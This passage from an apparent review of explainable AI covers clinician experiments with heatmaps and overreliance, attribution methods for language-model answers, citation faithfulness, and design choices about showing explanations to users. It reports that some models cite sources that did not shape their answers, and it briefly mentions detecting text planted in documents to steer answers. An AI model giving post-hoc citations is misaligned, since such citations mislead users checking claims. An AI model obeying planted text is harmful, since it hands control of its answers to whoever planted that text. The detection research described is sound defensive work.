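The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment on whether clinicians would notice such a warning. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

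Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations undid about a fifth of the harm from the biased models, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Even at the top of that range, more than a third of the harm would remain.

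The explanations did contain the information clinicians needed. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as signs of low bone density in patients over 80. An engineer who saw this in many X-rays would have good reason to test whether the model was using age, but a clinician with one patient saw a bright patch over some bone, with nothing to connect it to age. Heatmaps from sound models also often miss the disease, so one odd heatmap may not have seemed worth acting on.

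Whether predictions improve accuracy overall also depends on how often the model is wrong. If these average effects held in practice, predictions without explanations would lower overall accuracy once more than about 20% of cases came from a biased model. With explanations, the threshold would be about 33%, but the estimates are too uncertain for that difference to be reliable.

### When the explanation can be wrong as well

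In the Michigan experiment, the biased models' explanations gave clinicians a reason to doubt the models. In practice, a model can give a sensible explanation for a wrong diagnosis or a poor explanation for a right one. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested all four combinations of diagnosis and explanation on 85 medical students and doctors. Most had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists.

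Each participant judged 80 X-rays, and the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, for each. Participants saw only the suggestion for 20 X-rays, the suggestion and a Grad-CAM heatmap for another 20, the suggestion and a written explanation for another 20, and all three for the remaining 20. The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences in real radiology reports. The researchers told participants that they were using four different AI models, although the same network made all the suggestions. They chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

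Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, which is different from how faithful it was to the model. If a model relies on a hospital's tag, a heatmap that highlights the tag is clinically wrong but faithful, and a doctor should find it very useful.

Over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But this average hid differences in opposite directions.

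| Cases | Difference in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI wrong | Text alone was 6.2 points worse than heatmaps alone, and 7.3 worse than both together |
| AI right, poor explanation | Text alone was 6.6 points better than heatmaps alone, and 5.7 better than both together |
| AI right with a good explanation, or wrong with a poor one | Both together were 6.3 points better than no explanation, and 4.5 better than heatmaps alone |
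| AI right with a poor explanation, or wrong with a good one | Heatmaps alone were 4.9 points worse than no explanation |

Text explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Heatmaps were less persuasive, and a bad one could expose an error. Participants who correctly rejected a suggestion rated heatmaps with less correct information as more useful. But poor heatmaps also led people to reject correct suggestions.

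The benefit of combining heatmaps with text remained statistically significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, but some of the other differences didn't. The size of the benefit is less certain, because they report the gain over no explanation as both 6.3 and 4.3 points. Doctors also can't use an explanation only when its quality matches the AI's, because that requires knowing whether the AI is right.

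The overall result might be better in ordinary use. Wrong suggestions usually came with worse explanations, a pattern that helps people. Kayser and colleagues selected cases to cover the full range of explanation quality, so misleading combinations may have been more common in the experiment than in a hospital.

Participants' preferences did not predict these effects well. On average, they ranked text highest and heatmaps lowest, and they estimated that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. Heatmaps increased the average time per X-ray from 36.0 to 39.6 seconds.

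### What heatmaps add to a prediction

Doctors who do better with an explained prediction may be benefiting only from the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues summarize an experiment by Jin and colleagues that separated the effect of the prediction from that of the heatmap. In it, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the heatmap was added, but the second gain was not statistically significant. When surgeons changed a decision because of a heatmap, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

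Other experiments in the review had similar results. Natali and colleagues found no improvement when they added coloured heatmaps to the AI predictions shown to 16 orthopaedists. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, including maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians' diagnoses were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest one.

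Radiologists benefited from explanations in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). They looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with help from an AI that either did or did not explain its predictions. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on diseased and healthy images, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

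Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the difference must have come from healthy images. Given the averages, radiologists must have correctly cleared about 77% of healthy images with explanations and 68% without. Fewer false alarms would spare patients unnecessary follow-up, but the explanations didn't help radiologists find more disease.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) report a larger benefit in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, though their study was much smaller. Eight sleep specialists marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain activity and other signals. They worked alone, with a black-box AI, or with an AI that showed which signals contributed to each detection. The attribution method was DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

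When the specialists used the AI to check arousals they had already marked, their median performance was about 30% better with the explained version than with the black box. However, the explained version also showed the model's confidence and its decision threshold, so the attributions may not have caused the improvement. The benefit also appeared when Kraft and colleagues scored the specialists against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, but anything that made the specialists agree with the AI more often would tend to raise that score.

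The specialists took longer with the explained version but strongly preferred it to the black box, and seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes. Because only eight took part, their preference may not be typical of the profession.

### Comparing heatmaps with other explanations

Most of these experiments used local explanations, which point to the evidence in the patient's own image. A global explanation instead shows the doctor what the model treats as typical of a disease. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in an experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-ray cases with advice from a simulated AI that was about as accurate as an expert, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*.

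Kraft and colleagues summarize the result by saying that local explanations improved both accuracy and willingness to accept the AI's advice, compared with global ones. Greater willingness helps only when the advice is right, and the physicians were also swayed by wrong advice. Prinster and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected physicians' performance and trust even when they weren't aware of it, so asking them which type they find useful wouldn't have revealed the effect. Paul Yi, a senior author, told the study's publisher, the radiology society RSNA, that radiologists need to "stay mindful of our diagnostic patterns and training".

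Seeing similar past cases may encourage doctors to make their own comparisons. In another experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, Cabitza and colleagues showed such cases to 16 doctors, whose accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The gain was statistically significant, but both the gain and the group were small. The review finds examples more promising than heatmaps, but its strongest evidence comes from the study of 118 people who weren't medical experts.

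Ten radiologists gave poor ratings to attributions from an AI for prostate MRI, mainly because the attributions highlighted the wrong places. In another experiment, seven radiologists responded well to an interactive prostate MRI system that explained its findings in clinical terms. The experiments also differed in other ways, so they don't show that the type of explanation caused the different reactions.

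Explanations can also help doctors catch some errors but not others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists who used three types of explanation to stage cancer (judge how far it has spread). One type let them verify individual lesions and catch local mistakes, but didn't let them check how the AI had reached the overall stage. Another type matched their clinical reasoning, and they trusted it most, but it took more mental effort to use.

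The wording of written advice matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026) describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists advised by a large language model did best when it explained its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

### Whether experience protects doctors

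Explanations seem to help less experienced doctors more, since a specialist who can already see pneumonia on an X-ray has little use for a highlight over it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found that explanations helped physicians who weren't radiology specialists when the advice was correct. Kraft and colleagues note in their account of the experiment that specialists didn't benefit significantly.

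But experience alone doesn't determine who benefits from explanations. The radiologists who looked for lung lesions were specialists, and they did better with explanations. In Cabitza and colleagues' experiment, seeing similar cases helped specialists in particular.

Experience doesn't reliably prevent overreliance either. In an experiment that Ud Din and colleagues discuss separately from their 51 studies, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists. Heatmaps, with or without numerical information, didn't reduce the radiologists' overreliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how radiologists respond to highlighting rather than how good any attribution method is.

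One possible reason is that doctors don't study explanations more carefully when they need to. Nagendran and colleagues tracked doctors' eye movements and found that the doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### Trust is easier to raise than accuracy

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) reviewed seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In a survey of pathologists by Evans and colleagues, 70% agreed that highlighting the important areas of an image increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. Buijing and Sent's study of melanoma detection found that trust varied considerably with the explanation method.

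The larger review by Ud Din and colleagues shows how much the findings depend on the question researchers ask. For each outcome, the table includes only studies that measured it directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as whether doctors reject wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

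The figure for decisions probably overstates the benefit of explanations, because some of the studies compared doctors using explained AI with doctors working alone. The two studies that found a safety benefit showed doctors similar cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis, rather than ordinary heatmaps. In one of the other four studies, ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions, even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones.

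Doctors can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a test of 27 ophthalmologists, who often thought they understood six kinds of AI output better than they did.

### What simulated cases leave out

Some experiments don't test what happens when the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports better decisions with explanations, but its simulated system gave only correct advice. Explanations that only persuaded clinicians to agree with the system would therefore also have improved their decisions.

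Researchers choose how many AI errors to include in an experiment. Half of the AI predictions in the Michigan experiment came from biased models, and 30% of the suggestions in Kayser and colleagues' experiment were wrong. Doctors may be more alert in such experiments than after months of using a system that is nearly always right. None of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed followed doctors long enough to find out.

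Simulated cases also simplify the doctor's work. Kayser and colleagues asked about one finding per X-ray, gave participants breaks and doubled the pay of the top performers. In a hospital, the doctor may have to notice a second disease that the AI didn't flag, while other patients wait. A doctor who spends time checking the highlighted region might overlook the rest of the image, and a study limited to one suggested finding per image wouldn't detect that mistake.

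Only four of the 51 studies tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic but, according to Ud Din and colleagues, didn't change their diagnoses. Because the physicians received the predictions and heatmaps together, we can't tell what the heatmaps contributed. In another, Liu and colleagues reported significantly better grading of narrowed neck arteries from ultrasound at three centres. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients were better off.

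## Highlighting the text behind a language model's answer

A chest X-ray classifier produces one score for each disease, so an attribution method only has to explain a single number. A chatbot's answer can be hundreds of words long, and the model computes each word from the question, the words it has already written and perhaps several long documents. The company that runs the model may also keep its weights private, which rules out attribution methods that need gradients.

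*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the problem by explaining one statement at a time and scoring whole sentences of the supplied text, called the context. It explains the probability that the model writes the statement. This is the product of the probabilities of the statement's tokens, the words or parts of words that the model produces one by one. If a statement has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.648.

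### How ContextCite works

1. Remove a random half or so of the sentences in the context, deciding on each one by the toss of a coin.
2. Compute the probability p of the original statement given what remains, without generating a new answer.
3. Convert p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
4. Repeat, then fit a linear model with one weight per sentence. The weights are the attribution scores.

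Like LIME, ContextCite fits a linear model. It uses LASSO, which penalizes the size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits text because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Suppose a customer asks whether her plan covers a cracked phone screen, and the chatbot answers, "Your plan covers cracked screens." Its context contains three sentences:

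- A: "The Premium plan covers cracked screens."
- B: "This customer has the Basic plan."
- C: "Repairs take five working days."

The probabilities below are invented, and C makes no difference to any of them.

| Sentences kept, with or without C | Probability of the answer | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 1.4 |
| A | 90% | 2.2 |
| B | 4.7% | −3.0 |
| Neither | 10% | −2.2 |

Keeping A raises the log odds by 4.4 whether or not B is there, and keeping B lowers them by 0.8. The scores are therefore 4.4 for A, −0.8 for B and 0 for C, though the penalty shrinks them slightly. The model's wrong answer came mainly from A, a true sentence about a different plan.

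ContextCite's linear model fits badly when the context repeats information. If two documents contain the same fact, removing one changes nothing, because the other remains. ContextCite would split the credit between them and wrongly predict that removing either one matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the linear model's predictions on a few removals that weren't used to fit it. They also warn that a statement may get no attribution to the context if it follows from an earlier one. In the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," for example, the language model could infer the second sentence from the first.

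On three datasets and two small models, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. The main test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's probability fell. This is a reasonable test of what caused a statement, but it favours methods that learn from removals, as ContextCite does.

### Faster methods and longer conversations

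ContextCite's 32 removals make an attribution about 32 times as expensive as the answer, although they can run in parallel and also serve for every other statement in that answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid repeating the work for each new answer. Their method, AT2, uses the model's attention heads, components that each assign weights to earlier tokens as the model writes. Averaging those weights over all heads gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others, so AT2 learns a coefficient θₕ for each head h:

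score of a source = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from head h to that source)

Learning AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one run, and the results are about as good as those from fitting a new linear model to many removals. AT2 can also attribute a final answer to the intermediate reasoning that the model wrote before it. But the method needs the attention weights, which a closed service doesn't normally provide.

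*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) uses a single attention head to locate the answer in the context. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives to score individual tokens, and takes 1,230 seconds to process 1,000 examples of 2,048 tokens each. Splitting the input into overlapping windows cuts this to 690 seconds but makes the attributions slightly worse.

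In a long conversation, all of these methods can stop at a recent message instead of tracing a claim back to its original source. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline chatbot that told a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund." Single-pass attribution gave the highest score to the message just before it, which confirmed a cancellation and contained nothing about insurance. The claim came from an earlier message about eligibility, which had combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record.

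Tokengeist traces a chatbot's answer to earlier messages. If the chatbot wrote any of those messages, Tokengeist traces them in turn until it reaches something the user or the system supplied. Across four open models, single-pass attribution found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while Tokengeist found 82% to 94%. Language models produced the reference answers, and people reviewed a sample. Tokengeist can also trace a closed model's conversation by running an open model over the transcript. This shows where the information appeared earlier but can't establish what the closed model used.

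### Correcting what the model was given

An engineer who sees the scores for the phone-plan answer can try to fix it without retraining the model. The engineer can first remove A alone and confirm that the answer changes. The engineer can then rewrite A as "Only the Premium plan covers cracked screens," or change the prompt to require a check of the customer's plan, and repeat the question for customers on both plans. If no sentence scores highly, the model may have relied on what it learned in training, and correcting the documents might not help.

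Attributions can also be used to shorten the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had a model answer questions, kept only the sentences with the highest ContextCite scores, and had it answer again. Accuracy improved on two question-answering datasets, even though those sentences had also produced the first answer. The model had probably found the right passage but went wrong because of the irrelevant text around it. Pruning can't help when the model chose the wrong passage. On one of the datasets, pruning with AT2 improved answers more than pruning with 32 removals.

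A third use is finding text that someone has planted in a document to control the answer. In three tests, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 85% to 99% of cases. A person still has to read the top-scoring sentences, because a high score is just as likely to belong to a good source.

### Causes, supporting passages and citations

Unlike the engineer, the customer with the cracked screen wants to know whether the claim is true, and the passage that led the model to make it may not be enough for her to determine that.

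| Link between passage and claim | How to test it | In the phone-plan example |
|---|---|---|
| The passage caused the claim | Remove the passage and see whether the claim becomes less likely | A |
| The passage supports the claim | Read the passage and see whether the claim follows from it | None, and B contradicts it |
| The model cites the passage | Look for the citation, then run both other tests | Could be any of the three |

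A passage can also support a claim without having caused the model to make it. If a model can already answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany without any documents, removing a document that confirms this may not change the answer, so ContextCite would give that document a low score. A reader checking the fact would still find the document useful.

Most chatbots show citations that the model writes itself. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and influenced it. They copied a few words from an answer by the model Command R+ into a document it hadn't cited, then asked the question again. Command R+ cited the altered document 57% of the time if it was relevant to the question, and 12% of the time if they had picked it at random.

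In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and added a comparison in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still available.

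Planting the words moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about seven percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan measured how often planted words can move a citation, so the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower than the one in seven they describe as unfaithful.

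*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks for the internal components that produce citations, and reports correcting some failures by manipulating those components. Users without access to them can only read the cited passage, which lets them check whether it supports the answer but not whether it caused the model to give that answer.

### How people read highlighted words

Even a faithful highlight can mislead if people misjudge its strength. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences each, with every word shaded to show its importance to a model. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been. The shading was random, so their ratings should have depended only on the colour.

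The ratings also depended on the word's length, its position, its capitalization, how positive or negative it was, and the length of the sentence. Workers tended to underrate short words, perhaps because short words have a smaller coloured area. This matters for words such as "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Word length also affected ratings in a German version of the experiment and with real Integrated Gradients scores. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length, and adjusting the colours reduced some of the other distortions.

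Highlights that people like may not help them. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people questions about short texts, along with an AI's answers and various explanations. Some participants saw words that other people had highlighted to justify the answer, and others saw highlights from Integrated Gradients or a form of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the machine ones.

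People who trusted the AI more, or were more satisfied with the explanations, tended to do worse at the task. The people who saw Integrated Gradients explanations had the highest scores, even though that method had the lowest ratings. Two groups without explanations also scored higher than the group with human highlights, although the differences between groups weren't significant overall. The AI was wrong half the time by design, so distrust helped more than it would with a more accurate system. Pafla and colleagues call the underlying problem a dilemma, because a good explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing.

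### Whether sources change reliance on chatbots

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links to sources separately from written explanations. Its 308 participants each saw eight difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Each answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

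| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the chatbot was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and few of the heatmaps tested on people have done both. At these rates, people would decide correctly most often with sources alone if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation would do better above that. Most people get these questions wrong unaided, so the rates could be quite different for easier ones.

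Most people got this benefit while opening few or no sources, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click, though those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. All the sources were real and relevant, which isn't true of every chatbot's sources.

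Citations can also raise trust when they are irrelevant to the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate its answers. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were taken at random from other people's questions, though they trusted random citations less than valid ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and they rated the answers they checked lower. The experiment collected only ratings and did not test whether citations led anyone to accept a wrong answer.

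Highlights inside the text may have a similar effect. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlights linking parts of the answer to facts in the question. The highlights cut checking time by nearly 25% but made students more likely to believe an answer was right.

People check much more when checking is the task and the evidence is easy to reach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking experiment in which people could reveal two passages of evidence beside each of the model's verdicts. Of the participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations didn't increase overreliance in this experiment, and people often used the evidence to recognize a persuasive but misleading explanation.

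Passages found without an attribution method can also help people check an answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages found by keyword search, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They were faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as accurate. The explanation also saved time, but people relied on it too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long. The keyword search used no information about how the model had produced its answer, so these users needed only the relevant text to check it.

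## Deciding whether to show users an attribution, and in what form

A source passage gives chatbot users evidence about the answer, while a heatmap gives them evidence about the model. Whether a heatmap helps depends on the task and the user. A team can decide whether to show one by asking four questions, starting with the easiest to answer.

| Question | How to answer it | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
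| Can this user check the output from what the heatmap highlights? | Ask a few users to talk through right and wrong outputs | Look for evidence they can check, such as a source passage |
| Do heatmaps look different when the output is wrong? | Mix right and wrong outputs, and ask users to guess which are wrong | Keep the heatmaps for engineers |
| Do heatmaps expose more errors than simpler aids? | Compare them with the model's confidence, similar examples and withholding doubtful outputs | Use the simpler aid |
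| Do users make better decisions with them? | Run a trial with the intended users and plenty of wrong outputs | Leave them out |

### When an explanation makes checking worthwhile

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong outputs partly because checking them doesn't seem worth the effort. In five experiments, they asked 731 people to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. In most of the experiments, each maze had four possible exits and the AI was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

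The drawn route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in small or medium ones. A written route ("left, up, right") did not reduce overreliance more than the AI's answer alone. Paying a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, rather than one cent, also reduced overreliance. When the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

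A simple calculation shows how one account can explain all these results. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to the user, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer unchecked gives 8 points on average. Checking gives 10 points minus the effort of checking, if we ignore the work of correcting any error, so it is better only when that effort is less than 2 points. The effort values below are invented.

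| Situation | Effort of checking | Most that checking is worth | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, no route | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Large maze, no route | 6 | 2 | No |
| Large maze, drawn route | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Large maze, written route | 5 | 2 | No |
| Large maze, no route, right answer worth 40 | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Large maze, drawn route, AI right 98% of the time | 1 | 0.2 | No |

The experiments didn't test the last row, but it suggests a problem for accurate models. The rarer a model's errors are, the less effort checking must take for people to do it.

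Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) ask whether an explanation lets people verify the AI's answer. If an AI says where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can't confirm the answer from the highlight, because the rest of the review may be negative.

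Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the remaining three they did, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classify 20 of the 29 explanations as feature importance or attribution maps, and none of those is among the five successes. The split is suspiciously neat, however, because they judged what counted as verification when the results were already known.

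The two accounts agree on most practical points. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, and cite the maze experiments as evidence that an explanation can help by making verification easier. They differ over how many tasks could benefit from explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some explanations failed in earlier experiments because they didn't save enough effort. Fok and Weld think most of the tasks in those experiments can't be verified easily, whatever the explanation. For example, nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend next year, so a clearer bar chart or a larger bonus wouldn't help much.

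The maze results therefore don't transfer directly to heatmaps. The drawn route was a complete solution that anyone could check against the walls, whereas a heatmap over a woman's face gives users no way to check the label "nurse". A highlight over a suspected lung lesion is closer to the maze, because a radiologist can examine that spot and decide nothing is there. But the highlight can't show that the rest of the lung is healthy. This may be why explanations helped radiologists clear healthy X-rays without helping them find more disease.

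### Making users think first

People may not check an AI's output even when they can. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an output. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, and explained its suggested replacements by their carbohydrate content and similarity in flavour.

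In two ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these designs added a note when the AI was uncertain. In the thinking-first designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. The table combines the designs of each kind.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Thinking-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
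| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Copied the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Because a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People apparently became more sceptical of correct suggestions too.

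The evidence that people liked the thinking-first designs less is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. People rated these designs as more complex, but their average ratings for trust and wanting to use the system were only slightly lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. The stronger evidence is a correlation between liking or trusting a system more and doing worse when the AI was wrong. A team that chose a design by user ratings could easily choose one that lets more errors through.

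Asking users for a first answer makes sense when errors are serious and cases are few. It would be a nuisance for an editor with 300 captions to approve, and it can't help someone who has no way of judging the answer. People in the meal experiment could judge it because they could see in the photograph that the AI had missed the rice.

### Comparing heatmaps of right and wrong outputs

An odd heatmap might be a useful warning even if a user can't verify the output. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and users find the heatmap odd for 60% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones. They will flag 60 wrong outputs and 180 right ones. An odd heatmap then raises the chance of an error from 10% to 25%, so the output is still probably right.

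Users who rejected every flagged output would discard three correct answers for each error they caught. Sending the 240 flagged outputs for a second opinion could catch up to 60 of the 100 errors. The heatmap is useful here only if a second opinion is available.

Fok and Weld describe the same two weaknesses. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, which accounts for the 40 errors nobody flags. It can also be right for a bad reason, as in the 180 false alarms, and the user must work out the answer without help.

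In an afternoon, a team can show some intended users a few hundred old cases with heatmaps and measure how often they flag right and wrong outputs. If users flag both equally often, the heatmaps aren't helping them spot errors.

### Confidence, similar examples and abstention

The team can use the same past cases to compare the attribution-based warning with the model's confidence. They flag the 240 outputs with the lowest confidence and count the errors among them. If there are more than 60, confidence is the better warning.

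Confidence also had the larger effect in *The Explanation Scope Does Not Fit All*. Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two of their experiments, in which 242 people judged loan applications or job candidates with advice from an AI. Everyone saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw scores for the features of the case they were judging (a local explanation), and others saw rules or a summary of the model's general behavior.

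When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8 compared with low confidence, and local explanations multiplied them by 1.5 compared with general ones. The model's estimated accuracy was about 49% with low confidence and a general explanation, 59% with low confidence and a local one, and 73% with high confidence and a general one. The analysis had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether local explanations were better than none.

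When the AI was wrong and unconfident, the effect of local explanations seemed to depend on need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The explanations reduced copying of the AI's answer from about 28% to 11% among people low in this trait, but increased it from 17% to about 24% among people high in it. Cau and Spano suggest tailoring explanations to the user, but the result comes from only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The published coefficients also imply much higher rates of copying in the hiring task, about 81% and 62% for people low in the trait.

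Other experiments don't show the same pattern. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no such interaction in large mazes. Buçinca and colleagues found that thinking-first designs helped both groups identify the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only people high in need for cognition got significantly better at choosing the best replacement. The evidence is mixed, so a personality questionnaire isn't yet a sound basis for deciding who sees a heatmap.

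Similar examples are worth including in the comparison when users can see differences between classes. These examples did better than heatmaps on everyday photographs but not on dog breeds.

The model can also abstain, withholding doubtful outputs and leaving those cases to people. In the meal experiment, this might at best have raised overall accuracy with the ordinary designs from 56% to about 66%. That estimate assumes that the AI would have withheld its output on exactly the questions it got wrong, and that people would then have done as well on those questions as people working alone.

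No real model's confidence scores identify its errors perfectly. But if the 240 least confident outputs in the earlier example contained 70 of the 100 errors, withholding them would lower the error rate among the outputs still shown from 10% to about 4%. People would then have to handle those 240 cases without the model's help, including 170 that the model had right.

### Deciding from a trial

Heatmaps that pass these comparisons still need a trial that measures users' decisions, with a control group that sees only the output and its confidence. Heatmaps will often reduce one kind of error and increase another. Suppose they reduce overreliance (accepting wrong outputs) from 50% to 40% but raise underreliance (rejecting right ones) from 5% to 8%. With 100 wrong outputs and 900 right ones, users accept 10 fewer wrong outputs and reject 27 more right ones. The heatmaps are then worth showing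 only if accepting a wrong output does at least 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true when the wrong output misses a cancer, but probably not when it is a caption that an editor can correct later.

The team should judge the display by results over many cases, not by whether each decision turned out well. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications that receive identical advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. No display could have led a user to accept the advice in one case and reject it in the other.

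### Heatmaps used to persuade

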